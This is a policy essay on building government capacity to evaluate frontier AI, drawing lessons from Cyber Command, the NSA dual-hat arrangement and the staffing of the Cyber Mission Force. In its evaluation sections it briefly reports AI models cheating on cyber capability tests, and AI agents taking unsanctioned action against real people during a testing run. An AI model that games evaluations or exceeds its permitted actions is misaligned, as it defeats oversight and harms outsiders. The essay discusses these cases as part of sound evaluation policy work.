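# Building government technical capacity for AI: lessons from Cyber Command and the Space Force

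## What a government needs in order to judge advanced technology for itself

State technical capacity is a government's ability to understand, test and judge a technology with its own people, tools and access. Since 2009, several governments have set up specialised organisations for cyber and space operations, where expertise was scarce. The best-known American examples are Cyber Command, which runs military operations on computer networks, and the Space Force, a branch of the armed forces created in 2019. Newer bodies test frontier models, which are the most capable AI models of their time or close to it. Britain opened its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025. The US Commerce Department has a much smaller testing centre, which began as the US AI Safety Institute and is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards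 for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The Pentagon also does some testing of its own.

The military bodies have had more time than the AI institutes to encounter problems. They needed experts whom private firms would pay more. They borrowed leaders and staff from older agencies, the armed services disagreed about who should own the work, and the technology changed faster than anyone could buy it. Staff at an AI institute would find most of these problems familiar. But little published work compares the two groups, so any lesson an AI testing body takes from Cyber Command is usually an inference, and some of these lessons fail because a laboratory works differently from a military organisation.

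The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crashes cars into walls with dummies inside, publishes the data and sets national standards. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) draws the comparison with AI, for which very little of this routine exists. Most of the expertise is held by the companies that make AI. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) located it in "a handful of companies" and described the government as playing catch-up. In 2023, the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* similarly argued that governments could not make effective AI policy until they understood the technology better.

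Events in spring 2026 suggest what can happen when a government lacks this capacity. Anthropic and OpenAI introduced Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5, which were far better than their predecessors at carrying out cyberattacks autonomously. According to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, the White House hastily assembled a task force and financial officials called in the heads of banks. Weeks later, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which protects the country's critical infrastructure, still had no access to Mythos. IFP is arguing for a bigger CAISSI budget, so it has an incentive to emphasize how unprepared the government was, but an agency still has a problem if it can't get access to a model it has to defend against.

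### Five needs

CSIS's *Six Questions Every DOD AI and Autonomy Program Manager Needs*, a think-tank guide for Pentagon staff who want to use AI, lists six inputs: mission, data, computing infrastructure, technical talent, user feedback, and budget. A body that judges technology instead of fielding it needs a somewhat different set: skilled people, legal authority, access to the systems, money and equipment, and a customer who acts on the findings. Training data matters less because the developer has already trained the model, but the body needs more authority and access because it doesn't own the model.

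A determined government can hire technical staff fairly quickly. When AISI's chair started work in June 2023, the responsible department employed one AI researcher. By May 2024, the institute had more than 30 technical researchers, according to the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024). Pay is the usual obstacle. In its cost estimate for CAISSI, IFP assumed that each technical employee would earn $195,200, the top of the ordinary federal pay scale in Washington in 2025, and would cost about $350,000 with overheads. It expected senior researchers to need higher salaries than that scale allows.

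A government body needs legal authority both to exist and to make others cooperate, and CAISI is weak on both. The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* criticises the lack of a statute authorising the centre, and the Commerce Secretary was able to redirect its mandate towards national security by announcement in June 2025. Cyber Command, by contrast, has its own section of the US Code. President Trump's executive order of June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), sets out a voluntary arrangement for cooperation. Developers may give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" receive them, but the order expressly gives no authority for mandatory licensing. The White House announced on August 3 that it had finalised the framework, but it did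 not release the document, the testing metrics or a start date, according to Wang (2026), *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*.

Access therefore depends on what developers will agree to, and it comes in degrees. An evaluator might get the public version of a model for a few days, or a version without safeguards for a month, with technical documents and help from the company's engineers. Testers with limited access can miss or overestimate a dangerous ability. Deeper access is riskier for the developer because it creates another way for its most valuable property to leak or be stolen. Researchers at RUSI, a British defence think tank, worked with outside experts to draw up a matrix that matches types of access to the security risks they bring (RUSI, 2026).

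ABC News reported in November 2026 that CAISSI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. IFP puts the figure at about $15 million because it also counts a loan from a federal technology fund. It estimates that a minimal centre would cost $26 million a year, and one able to do everything the administration has asked of it $84 million. IFP's formula implies that most of the larger figure, roughly $71 million, would go on staff and overheads, with $7 million for contracts and grants and less than $6 million for computing. These are an advocate's estimates, though IFP did check them against staffing at AISI and similar organisations.

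Planners most easily forget the need for a customer, someone who will use the findings. Crash-test results go to car buyers and to officials who write standards. AISI sends its findings to policymakers in Britain and abroad, to national security partners, and to developers, who can fix a weakness before release. In the United States, the developer may be the only one of these customers able to change a model in time, because the June order creates no means of blocking a release. The public no longer receives CAISI's findings, and in August 2026 members of Congress began asking why the centre had stopped publishing its reports.

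### What it takes to evaluate a frontier model

An evaluation tests what a model can do, what it tends to do and how well its safeguards hold. The simplest kind resembles an exam with automatic marking. To find out whether models would help criminals, the AI Security Institute (AISI) and other parts of the British government wrote a set of requests for advice on crime. AISI expanded the set by rewording and repeating the requests, put them to a variety of models, and had another model grade each reply as substantial help, insubstantial help or a refusal. In *Our Research Agenda*, AISI acknowledges that the test used only text, asked each question without any follow-up, and measured willingness to comply rather than how much damage the answer could do.

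Cyber evaluations take more work. AISI's staff first work with security partners such as the National Cyber Security Centre to identify scenarios in which AI could cause serious harm. They define the abilities a model would need in each scenario, then build tasks of rising difficulty, up to about the level of a professional. By May 2025 they had more than 80 automated tests. These run quickly, which helps when a release is close, but AISI's researchers found that they often fail to show the upper limit of what a model can do. To find that limit, teams of cyber and AI specialists work with the model directly, which AISI calls expert probing. They look for the hardest task the model can complete and the least human help it needs to do so.

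All this work has to start before the model is released to the public, or the findings come too late to change it. In May 2026 the centre that is now CAISSI announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, published by the centre's parent institute, NIST, reports that the centre had done more than 40 evaluations by then, some of them on advanced models that remained unreleased. Developers often supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed, because a refusal shows little about whether the model could have carried out a dangerous request, and someone may later find a way round the refusal.

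A government needs machine-learning engineers to get the best performance out of a model. Performance depends heavily on scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in steps, so engineers have to try several arrangements before they can trust a low score. High scores need checking too. IFP describes evaluators reading through hundreds of pages of a model's written reasoning to see whether it solved a problem properly or went wrong because of a faulty question. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

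The engineers cannot tell on their own whether a chemical procedure would work, so they need help from chemists, and likewise from biologists and specialists in computer intrusion. Governments already employ such people, but usually in other departments. IFP expects CAISSI to develop its tests on chemical, biological and nuclear dangers jointly with agencies such as the Department of Energy. NIST runs a group of experts from across government, the TRAINS Taskforce, partly for this purpose. Contractors are another source of expertise. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, a test of chemistry risks that Scale published in October 2026 under a partnership with CAISSI.

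The computing power available for testing a model affects the result as well as the speed. A model that can spend longer on a task, or make more attempts, may solve problems it can't solve under a tighter limit. AISI found in 2026 that raising the usual limits changed the measured ability of AI agents (models that act through software tools) and how fast the most advanced models seemed to be improving. IFP's allowance for computing, 8 per cent of staff costs and overheads, may therefore be too low.

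A government needs secure rooms and networks to protect both the developer's secrets and its own, and to contain the model during testing. The US agreements allow for testing in classified environments, where officials can draw on information that no company holds. During what AISI described as a routine cyber evaluation in 2026, AI agents took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations, and the institute has since tightened its testing environment. A government need not build every such facility from scratch. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu proposes using federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which already have secure facilities and technical staff.

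### Services, commands and two titles of law

The American military cases depend on a division of labour that has no close equivalent in civilian government. A military service, such as the Army or the Space Force, recruits, trains and equips people and manages their careers, which is called force generation. A combatant command then uses those people in operations. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) lists eleven such commands, including Cyber Command and Space Command. Orders go from the president to the Secretary of Defense and then to the commander, without passing through the service chiefs.

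A nursing agency and a hospital ward split their work in much the same way. The agency hires, trains, pays and promotes the nurses, and the ward manager decides which patients they look after. If the agency keeps sending nurses who have never worked in intensive care, the patients get worse treatment, but the manager cannot change the agency's training.

The United States has both a dedicated service and a dedicated command for space, but only a command for cyber. The Army, Navy, Air Force and Marine Corps each send their own people to Cyber Command, with differing standards and promotion rules, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Analysis of a Potential Cyber Military Service* (2026). AISI and CAISSI mostly hire their own specialists and put them to work themselves, so arguments about the split between the services that supply staff and the command that uses them do not carry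 over directly, though arguments about pay and training may.

American law also separates military from intelligence work. According to the Congressional Research Service (2018), the military organises, trains and equips its forces under Title 10 of the US Code. Title 10 is also the basis for military operations in cyberspace. Title 50 governs intelligence, including covert action. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) explains that for covert action the president must normally sign a written finding and notify the intelligence committees of Congress.

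In cyberspace the same intrusion can serve either purpose, and Congress has settled part of the overlap in the U.S. Code, which treats clandestine military cyber operations as traditional military activities. This exempts them from the covert-action rules, and the Secretary of Defense reports on them to the defence committees every quarter. The boundary matters most where one person works on both sides of it. The head of Cyber Command also directs the National Security Agency (NSA), the signals intelligence agency. Under the June 2026 order, the NSA director decides which AI models are capable enough in cyber operations to fall under the voluntary testing framework.

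### Four questions for each case

The five needs apply to any technical body. To compare actual organisations, it helps to ask where their people came from, who led them, who resisted them and who could make purchases.

A new organisation can train its own experts, borrow them or hire them from industry. Cyber Command started with people and equipment from the NSA, while AISI recruited from companies and universities. Borrowing is quick but leaves the organisation dependent on the lender, and hiring means competing with industry salaries.

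A new organisation may also depend on an older one for leadership. Dual-hatting, in which one person heads two organisations at once, can give the new one access to the older one's resources, but it may also bring in the older one's priorities. This arrangement also occurs outside the military. By November 2026, CAISSI had no permanent director, and the head of its parent institute was filling in.

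Resistance tends to come from whoever stands to lose staff, money or a mission. In the military cases, that mostly means the existing services and commands. For AI, the evidence is mixed on whether the companies being tested will resist. By August 2026 OpenAI had asked policymakers to give CAISSI more money and support, and its policy blueprint that June pointed to government capabilities that no company can replicate, such as access to classified intelligence. But a company that wants a competent tester may still object to giving that tester the power to stop a release.

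Buying depends on acquisition authority, the legal power to set requirements, sign contracts and manage purchases without going through another organisation. Most combatant commands have little of it because the services equip them. Congress has made an exception for Cyber Command, whose powers over budgets, purchases and personnel resemble those of a military department, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025). An AI testing body needs to buy fewer kinds of things, chiefly computing time, secure systems and the help of outside specialists, but it too may have to wait for a parent department to sign the contracts.

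## Cyber Command and the leader it shares with the National Security Agency

In 2008 someone put an infected flash drive into a Pentagon laptop in the Middle East. The malicious code spread through the department's networks, including classified ones, and made it possible to transfer data to servers under foreign control. *Defense Cybersecurity* (2017), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, gives the breach as background to Cyber Command's creation. Warner, in *US Cyber Command’s First Decade*, puts more weight on how the Pentagon had organised itself. Since 2004 it had divided its network operations between two small organisations, one for defence and one for attack, and the NSA director already headed the one for attack. Their modest successes helped convince Robert Gates, the Secretary of Defense, that a single commander should run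 both.

Gates signed the order on 23 June 2009. The Department of Defense's *Establishment of a Subordinate Unified U.S. Cyber Command Under U.S. Strategic Command* (2009) placed the new command under Strategic Command, which then ran military operations in cyberspace. The preferred headquarters was Fort Meade in Maryland, the NSA's campus. Gates also wrote that he would ask the president to put the NSA director in command. Cyber Command was due to start work by October 2009 but started on 21 May 2010. U.S. Strategic Command's *Full Operational Capability (FOC) of US Cyber Command* (2010) attributes the delay to the confirmation process for General Keith Alexander, the NSA director who became the first commander.

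The two older organisations brought just over 500 posts between them, but planners expected the headquarters to need more than 900 by 2012. The NSA supplied people and equipment, but the founders still skimped on staff. Admiral Michael Rogers, who succeeded Alexander in 2014, told Congress in 2015 that they had built the command "by cutting manning to the bone", giving up support functions so that it could start running missions sooner.

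In the defence act for 2017, Congress authorised Cyber Command's promotion to a full combatant command, and President Trump ordered the promotion that year. The change took effect on 4 May 2018, according to U.S. Cyber Command's *Our History*. The commander no longer answered to Strategic Command but still ran the NSA.

### Why one officer got both jobs

The NSA already had trained teams, hacking tools and secret ways into foreign networks, but it lacked the legal power to attack with them. Di Pane (2019) explains in *Should Cyber Command and the NSA Have Separate Leadership?*, a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, that the intelligence law, Title 50, does not let the agency destroy an adversary's data or damage its networks. Cyber Command had that authority under Title 10, but very little to use it with. Because one officer led both organizations, he could in effect lend the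 NSA's teams and tools to Cyber Command. Pentagon officials told GAO that they had wanted Cyber Command to start work faster and had wanted a single chain of command in cyberspace.

Dual-hatting is common in the American military. The head of European Command, for example, is also NATO's supreme commander in Europe. At Cyber Command and the NSA, many employees worked for both bodies, as their leader did. They would gather intelligence for the NSA and then, in the phrase Di Pane quotes, "flip their hat" to carry out a military operation.

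Officials expected the shared leadership to be temporary, according to DefenseScoop's *Trump’s cyber chief pick tells lawmakers he’ll assess efficacy of Cybercom-NSA dual-hat* (2026). President Obama considered a split in 2013, after Edward Snowden leaked NSA documents, but held back partly because he doubted that Cyber Command could operate alone. In December 2016, his administration wrote to Congress that the arrangement had once suited a "fledgling" command. Rogers also thought separation was right in the long term, according to The Cipher Brief, though he testified in May 2017 that splitting the leadership would make the mission less effective.

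The argument that Cyber Command is too weak to stand alone has faded since then. General Joshua Rudd, the present commander, told the Senate in April 2026 that it controlled nearly $4 billion of the Pentagon's budget. *Posture Statement of General Joshua M. Rudd* (Rudd, 2026) bases the case for the dual hat mainly on speed, since one person can decide for both organisations. The stopgap seems to have lasted beyond its original purpose because it also settled a conflict that a bigger budget does not remove.

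### The choice between spying and disruption

Suppose the NSA's hackers get into a server that an armed group uses for its messages and copy the traffic every day without the group's knowledge. Cyber Command then wants to cut the group's communications during a ground offensive, and the best way in is the one the NSA is already using. Attacking the server would end the copying and give the group good reason to investigate how the attackers got in. It might then close the same hole on its other machines. Holding off would keep the intelligence coming but leave troops facing an enemy that can still coordinate.

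Codebreakers in the Second World War had the same problem. In *Should NSA and CYBERCOM Split?*, the law scholar Robert Chesney (2017) argues that it comes up more often in cyberspace, and with less room for compromise, because spying and attacking often use identical means.

Attacking is also harder to reverse than listening, because an attack normally ends the listening for good, while an agency that keeps listening can usually still attack later. Chesney concludes that if the two bodies had separate leaders and nobody to decide between them, Cyber Command would usually win, because once it had acted there would be nothing left to argue about. The NSA could prevent this only if its director saw the operation coming and persuaded someone more senior to stop it.

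Under the dual hat, one person chooses between the two missions and may favor one of them, as Pentagon leaders believed Rogers did in 2016. They wanted Cyber Command to disrupt the Islamic State's propaganda, payments and internal messages. According to press reports that Chesney collects, the command started slowly and lacked the right staff and malware suited to the target. War on the Rocks quotes Ash Carter, who was Secretary of Defense at the time, as later complaining that even when the command produced something useful, the intelligence agencies tended to delay it or tried to block it. Such frustration reportedly contributed to an effort to have Obama remove Rogers.

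The campaign's results make Rogers's caution look more reasonable. By June 2017 American officials were telling the *New York Times* that the group's recruitment and communications hubs reappeared almost as quickly as Cyber Command could take them down. If an attack silences the group for only a few days, it isn't worth losing a good source of intelligence. Chesney thinks Rogers may well have been right, but an outsider can't be sure without knowing what the NSA learned through the access it kept.

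The same campaign led to another dispute, which the shared leader could not settle because it involved three agencies that do not answer to the NSA director. Some of the Islamic State's material sat on servers in other countries, including European allies. The CIA, the State Department and the FBI objected to operations there without the host governments' knowledge, and the National Security Council took weeks to resolve the matter.

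### The evidence for and against

GAO's 2017 report contains the fullest public list of arguments for and against the dual hat. Its auditors sent a questionnaire to 25 parts of the Pentagon, interviewed officials and read internal briefings. They got 14 complete replies on the dual hat, none from the four military services. They made no recommendation about whether to keep it.

Officials said that with a shared leader, the two staffs could coordinate more closely, share infrastructure and training, and get a decision from one person. With separate leaders, a disagreement might have to go up to the Secretary of Defense, the Director of National Intelligence or both.

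The list of disadvantages was longer. Cyber Command had heard that other commands feared the NSA would favor it when they all needed help. The two jobs together might be too much for one person. Staff found it hard to track which organization was paying for what, and the different aims of military and intelligence work caused tension between Cyber Command and the NSA. NSA officials also worried that Cyber Command's heavy use of their hacking tools made it more likely that someone would discover them.

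*Separating NSA and CYBERCOM?* (Chesney, 2017) advises caution about GAO's points because GAO gave each only a short paragraph, without the supporting documents or interview notes. GAO also presented only the Pentagon's view and apparently never asked the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which has an obvious interest in whether spying or disruption takes priority.

He also points out that some of the disadvantages come from sharing tools, and would remain under two leaders for as long as the sharing continued. These include the tension between the staffs and the exposure of NSA tools, which was a sensitive subject in 2017. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers had obtained and published a set of the agency's tools, one of which was then used in the WannaCry and NotPetya cyberattacks. Each use of a tool gives the target a chance to find it, but GAO did not estimate how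 much Cyber Command added to the risk. Chesney is more convinced by the complaint that Cyber Command relied too heavily on its easy access to the NSA's tools and was slower to build its own.

Chesney mainly argues that the government should settle on a new arbiter before any split, but he sees no easy candidate. Cyber Command would distrust the Director of National Intelligence, and the NSA would distrust the Secretary of Defense. A committee might reproduce the same quarrel unless someone neutral, such as the national security adviser, held the deciding vote. Others have replied that the government already has broader interagency procedures for such conflicts. In a later Lawfare post, Chesney was willing to assume they were right, though he did not know the details of those procedures.

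A former official told the *Washington Post* of a different danger, that after a split the NSA would stop giving Cyber Command the information it needs. Chesney's worry that Cyber Command would win too often could help explain why. If the NSA expected to lose most disputes over its accesses, it would have a good reason not to tell Cyber Command about them.

### Congress's conditions and the attempts at a split

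By September 2016 Carter and James Clapper, the Director of National Intelligence, both favoured separate leaders. Senator John McCain vowed to block them, and in December Congress wrote conditions into law. Before ending the dual hat, the Secretary of Defense and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior officer, must certify that a split would not pose unacceptable risks to Cyber Command's effectiveness. They must also confirm that:

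- each body has enough operational infrastructure for its own cyber missions;
- systems exist for planning and running military cyber operations, and for stopping them from clashing with other work;
- the available tools and weapons can achieve what commanders need;
- the means exist to collect intelligence and prepare for operations;
- staff can train, test their tools and rehearse missions;
- the Cyber Mission Force, the teams that carry out the command's operations, is fully operational.

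These conditions are worded so generally that Chesney thought an administration with the political will could certify most of them easily. The last is the most concrete, and the force met it in May 2018. The second concerns the central conflict but doesn't specify who should resolve it. The two people who must sign both come from the Pentagon, so the law gives the Director of National Intelligence no veto over a change that could cause the intelligence agencies to lose some of their sources.

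Money and time have been bigger obstacles. In 2017 the Pentagon sent the White House a plan for a split, but a Senate committee noticed that the following year's budget request included no money for it. Officials tried again in December 2020, in the last weeks of Trump's first term. Military leaders rebuffed them, according to The Record's *Trump signs defense bill allocating millions for Cyber Command*, and members of Congress objected strongly.

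Under President Biden, the retired general Joseph Dunford led a review in 2022 that favoured keeping the dual hat. Paul Nakasone, who then held both jobs, reported that it had found "substantial benefits" and "compelling evidence" for the arrangement. The review is hard for outsiders to check because it rests on classified operations, and Nakasone was not a neutral source.

Trump's advisers revived the idea of giving each organisation its own leader before his second term. Some intelligence officials believed that Cyber Command was hoarding the NSA's resources, and others disliked having a uniformed officer at the head of the world's largest spy agency. By about September 2025 the administration had quietly dropped the plan. The Record's *Cyber Command, NSA to remain under single leader* cites unnamed sources who said that senior officials expected to need up to three years to end the arrangement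 and another three to rebuild the two organisations. The White House seems to have issued no formal document recording the decision, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had told senators in June that the administration reserved the right to review the matter.

Congress added a further barrier to splitting the two roles in the defence act for 2026, which Trump signed in December 2025. The act bars the Pentagon from spending money to "reduce or diminish" the responsibilities, authorities or oversight of Cyber Command's leader. According to The Record, this effectively preserves the dual hat. The protection is indirect, since the quoted words concern the commander's powers and do not mention the NSA.

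### One dismissal, two vacancies

In April 2025 Trump fired General Timothy Haugh, who led both bodies, and Wendy Noble, his civilian deputy at the NSA. Laura Loomer, a far-right activist, claimed credit for the firings. Under Gates's 2009 order, each deputy was to take one of the two jobs during a vacancy until a new general or admiral arrived. With Noble also gone, Lieutenant General William Hartman, Cyber Command's deputy commander, led both bodies in an acting capacity for almost a year.

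Hartman supported the dual hat and had led the Cyber National Mission Force, which defends the country against foreign hackers. Reporters expected Trump to nominate him, but Trump chose Rudd, a special forces officer who was then deputy head of Indo-Pacific Command. The Senate confirmed Rudd in March 2026 by 71 votes to 29. According to The Record's *Rudd confirmed to head NSA, Cyber Command after near year-long vacancy*, Rudd had no experience in cyber operations or signals intelligence. Senator Ron Wyden opposed the nomination partly for that reason and partly because Rudd would not explicitly rule out using the NSA's surveillance tools on Americans without a warrant.

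The first three commanders all had long experience in intelligence work when they took the post. This matters because the argument for a single arbiter assumes that the leader understands what each side would lose. A newcomer can learn and rely on deputies in the meantime, but the deputies then do much of the arbitrating. At a hearing in January, Rudd promised to keep assessing whether one leader was the most effective arrangement, but by April, a month into the job as commander, Rudd was defending it.

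### The NSA reorganisation

In early September 2026 Rudd told NSA staff that the agency would replace its directorates with five "mission centers" for China, cybersecurity, artificial intelligence, combat support and global intelligence. Matishak (2026) reports in *Thorough reorganization at NSA will create five 'mission centers'* that Rudd allowed 30 days to make the changes and that the centres should be fully working by January 2027. Unnamed sources said the purpose is to get intelligence to the battlefield faster. One current and one former official said the leadership knew that the speed of the change would "break things".

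The NSA has a poor record with such changes. About a decade ago it tried to merge its offensive and defensive sides in a programme called NSA21, which current and former officials told Matishak they considered a failure. More recently, it abandoned another plan, EVO25. Nakasone, who now sits on OpenAI's board, called the new overhaul "probably necessary" but said its success would depend on how the agency carried it out (Otto, 2026, *Former NSA chief Nakasone says agency overhaul is ‘probably needed’*). He also pointed to the age of the government's national security workforce, in which 13.5 per cent of people could retire immediately and only a tenth are under 30.

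Matishak found it unclear how the changes would affect the NSA's relationship with Cyber Command, but their stated aim suggests that the shared leader now favors military needs. In 2016 the Pentagon complained that Rogers protected intelligence at the expense of military operations. Rudd is rebuilding the NSA around faster service to military customers, one of the largest of which is Rudd's own Cyber Command. Civilian users of the NSA's intelligence could reasonably worry that they will get lower priority, though no published evidence yet shows that this has happened.

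### What borrowing gained and cost

Cyber Command could begin operations years before it had enough skilled people of its own, because it borrowed people who already had the skills. In 2018 the head of the Army's cyber command told senators that an average operator could spend half of a six-year enlistment in training. Borrowing also kept the country from paying twice for some very scarce experts. Di Pane's main practical objection to a split is that both bodies recruit the same kind of person, so people who now work for both might have to choose.

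The borrowed staff also brought the NSA's cautious habits. A spy agency is careful because one mistake can lose a source, and Cyber Command based many of its procedures for approving operations on the NSA's way of judging risk. Critics say this made it too timid for a military command. Andrew Schoka called for an end to the dual hat in *Cyber Command, the NSA, and Operating in Cyberspace* (2019), written while he worked at Cyber Command. The complaint is plausible, but the White House was also restricting cyber operations in those years, so it's hard to tell how much of the timidity came from the NSA. In a 2012 directive, Obama told agencies to take the least action necessary against a threat.

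Dependence on the NSA was probably the larger drawback. In 2017, seven years after it opened, Cyber Command still relied heavily on the NSA's tools and infrastructure, and its commander said that a change of leadership would harm its work. Because it could borrow from the NSA, Cyber Command had less urgent need to build the dull parts of an organisation, such as support staff and separate systems, and it could not separate from the NSA without them.

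The NSA also could not supply enough people for the work that followed. Rudd told the Senate in April 2026 that when the Pentagon founded the command in 2010 and authorised its operational teams in 2012, it had not fully foreseen what sustained, large-scale operations would require. The armed services had to supply most of those teams.

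## How four services staffed the Cyber Mission Force

The Pentagon began building those teams, the Cyber Mission Force, in 2013, according to GAO's *DOD Training* (2019). By May 2018 Cyber Command had declared all 133 teams fully operational, meaning that each supposedly had enough trained and equipped people for its missions. The force had about 6,200 members, some of them civilians. *United States Cyber Force* (2024), a study by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank, puts that at less than 3 per cent of the Pentagon's cyberspace operations forces. Most of the others run and defend the department's networks.

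There were four types of team:

- 13 national mission teams, which track foreign hackers and block their attacks on the United States;
- 27 combat mission teams, which carry out cyber operations for other combatant commands;
- 68 protection teams, which defend the Pentagon's networks;
- 25 support teams, which supply analysis and planning to the national and combat teams.

The Army supplied 41 teams, the Navy 40, the Air Force 39 and the Marine Corps 13. In 2022 the Pentagon announced 14 more, which would add about 600 people, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2023 NDAA*. By mid-2023 the expansion was late. The Navy needed a few years to improve its existing teams before it could form new ones.

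MeriTalk's *GAO Report Finds Cyber Mission Force Training Gaps* lists four phases of training: basic, foundation, collective (training with a team) and sustainment (keeping the team's skills up). Once the 133 teams existed, the Pentagon made the services responsible for the foundation courses. GAO found that the Army and the Air Force had set no dates for checking that their people had completed those courses to Cyber Command's standards.

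### From recruit to operator

Interactive on-net operators, who break into an adversary's systems to spy on or disrupt them, have one of the most demanding jobs on a team. A Marine who enlisted in about 2020 to do this work first went through basic training, then took a course in their career field that could last from a few weeks to several months. After reaching Cyber Command, the Marine still had to qualify as an operator.

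GAO's *Military Cyber Personnel* (2022) found that qualifying took one to nearly three years. Army, Air Force and Marine officials estimated the cost at $220,000 to $500,000 a person, though GAO could not check this because the price changed with the contract and the number of students. A Marine who started as early as possible would finish with about 13 months left to serve, because the Marine Corps required no extra service in return for the training.

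At the end of those 13 months, the Marine could sign on for another four years and receive a bonus of between $29,000 and $53,000. Private firms were offering two or three times a military operator's pay, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon releases ‘revised’ plan to boost cyber talent, ‘domain mastery’*. The Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, has acknowledged that operators might spend three years in a critical cyber job before having to move to an unrelated one. Their skills faded, and many left instead.

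The Navy and the Air Force got more service for the money they spent on training because both required three years of service afterward, which Air Force officials considered long enough for at least one full assignment. The Army had a general rule that officers owed three days of service for every day of training, but its regulations did not list the operator courses, so career counsellors lacked the information to apply it. GAO calculated that the rule would require 687 days of service, which implies only about 229 days of countable training. Many people took far longer than that to qualify, partly because of long breaks between courses. Some Army officers took a year-long course costing hundreds of thousands of dollars and left soon after they qualified.

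Longer service obligations were a straightforward fix for this part of the problem. The Marine Corps set a requirement in January 2023. The Army set one for officers that August and had a similar rule for enlisted soldiers in place by early 2024. GAO has since closed all six of its recommendations as implemented. Longer obligations keep people in uniform, but a service can still move a trained operator to another job.

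### Four employers for the same job

The services also paid people differently for the same work. GAO's figures, mostly from 2020 to 2022, give an idea of the range:

| Service | Signing bonus for cyber recruits | Extra monthly pay | Service owed after operator training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Army | None | $1,000–1,500 in critical jobs | About 1.9 years for officers and 2.4 for enlisted soldiers, but hard to enforce |
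| Navy | $5,000, plus $30,000 after training, in one enlisted field | $150–300 for qualified operators | 3 years |
| Air Force | $36,000 in 2021, for a small share of people | None | 3 years |
| Marine Corps | $2,000 | $364 on average | None |

Basic pay differed too, because one service might give the same job to a sergeant and another to someone two ranks higher. FDD calculated that the salaries of two operators with four or five years' experience, working in the same place, could differ by more than $700 a month before any special pay.

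The bonuses were probably worth paying. Army officials told GAO that replacing an enlisted cyber specialist qualified as an operator cost about $400,000, while the bonus for keeping one was $92,000 over six years. Some people who take the bonus would have stayed anyway, but on these figures the Army breaks even if just under a quarter of them would otherwise have left. In 2017 GAO asked the Pentagon to develop measures of whether such payments were efficient, but five years later the Pentagon had not done so.

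Most of the services also could not easily tell which jobs they were failing to fill, because they counted people by career field, while Cyber Command assigned them by work role, such as operator or software developer. In 2021 the Army had filled 98 per cent of its posts for enlisted cyber operations specialists. But people from that field filled eight different roles at Cyber Command, and three of those roles, all of high value to the command, were critically short of staff. Only the Navy tracked people by work role in its main personnel records. The other three services had found ways to track work roles by April 2025, almost seven years after Cyber Command declared the teams complete.

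Each service also ran its own schools. FDD found that new cyber officers from the Air Force, Navy and Marine Corps arrived with no common set of skills, and that none of them could start work in even a basic role at Cyber Command. GAO has since recommended that the Pentagon consider merging similar courses, and the Pentagon agreed to look into it.

Promotion was also a problem. An Army lieutenant had to lead a platoon to move up, even though a good hacker might never have had another reason to lead one. One Marine captain told FDD that getting a master's degree in computer science instead of a war-college certificate had set back the captain's career. By FDD's count, more than 45 generals and admirals were involved in cyber work in the summer of 2023, and fewer than five of them had any technical experience in it.

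The Navy was the slowest to give its officers a career in cyber operations. Until February 2023 it grouped cyber officers with intelligence and information warfare officers, so they had less chance to build expertise. It already had a separate category for cyber warfare engineers and a certification programme for enlisted operators, so the delay mainly affected the officers who might have gone on to lead cyber units.

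### Were the teams ever ready?

The most serious accusation, made in FDD's interviews, is that the services reached the 2018 target partly by moving the same people from team to team. An Army captain described a "farcical shell game" in which soldiers left newly certified teams to fill the next ones awaiting certification. An Army Reserve major said most of the Army's protection teams never had more than 75 per cent of their intended staff. Another Army major said commanders kept turning to the same 50 people for the hardest problems.

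FDD interviewed 76 people over about a year. Of these, 34 per cent came from the Army, 30 per cent from the Navy and 26 per cent from the Air Force, with a few from the Marine Corps, the Space Force and the civilian workforce. FDD withheld their names and did not explain how it chose them. It was arguing for a separate cyber service, and people frustrated with the existing system probably had more reason to talk. At least 87 per cent were officers between the ranks of Army captain and colonel, or the equivalent. At most 13 per cent could have been enlisted, although in the Navy and the Marine Corps only enlisted people could train as on-net operators.

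GAO's evidence is less colourful but more reliable. Defense One's *Pentagon’s Cyber Mission Force Needs Better Training Plan* (2019) quotes the auditors' finding that by November 2018, six months after the teams were declared ready, many of the 133 no longer had all the trained people they needed and did not meet Cyber Command's own standards. Shuffling people between teams would explain the quick decline, but so would ordinary turnover in a force that took years to train replacements. The audit supports FDD's claim that many teams were below strength, but it does not prove that anyone had disguised this.

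Retention is harder to judge. A retired Navy captain told FDD that retention rates were "abysmal", and officials in every service told GAO that they struggled to keep qualified people. But GAO's data showed higher staffing levels than those remarks suggest. The Navy and the Air Force had filled more than 80 per cent of posts in nearly all their cyber career fields, and the Army had done so in most of its fields. Four of the six Marine fields fell short of that level, and the Marines had filled only 56 per cent of posts for enlisted defensive operators. The shortage seems to have been worst among experienced people in a few difficult roles, which is hard to see in the services' overall totals.

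### Why ships, aircraft and infantry come first

Suppose the head of the Navy has too few technically gifted sailors. A destroyer without enough people to run its radar may not be able to sail, and the head of the Navy has to answer for that. If a cyber team is short of an operator, it is Cyber Command's mission that suffers. The Navy pays to recruit and train both radar and cyber operators, but Cyber Command gets most of the benefit from the cyber operators.

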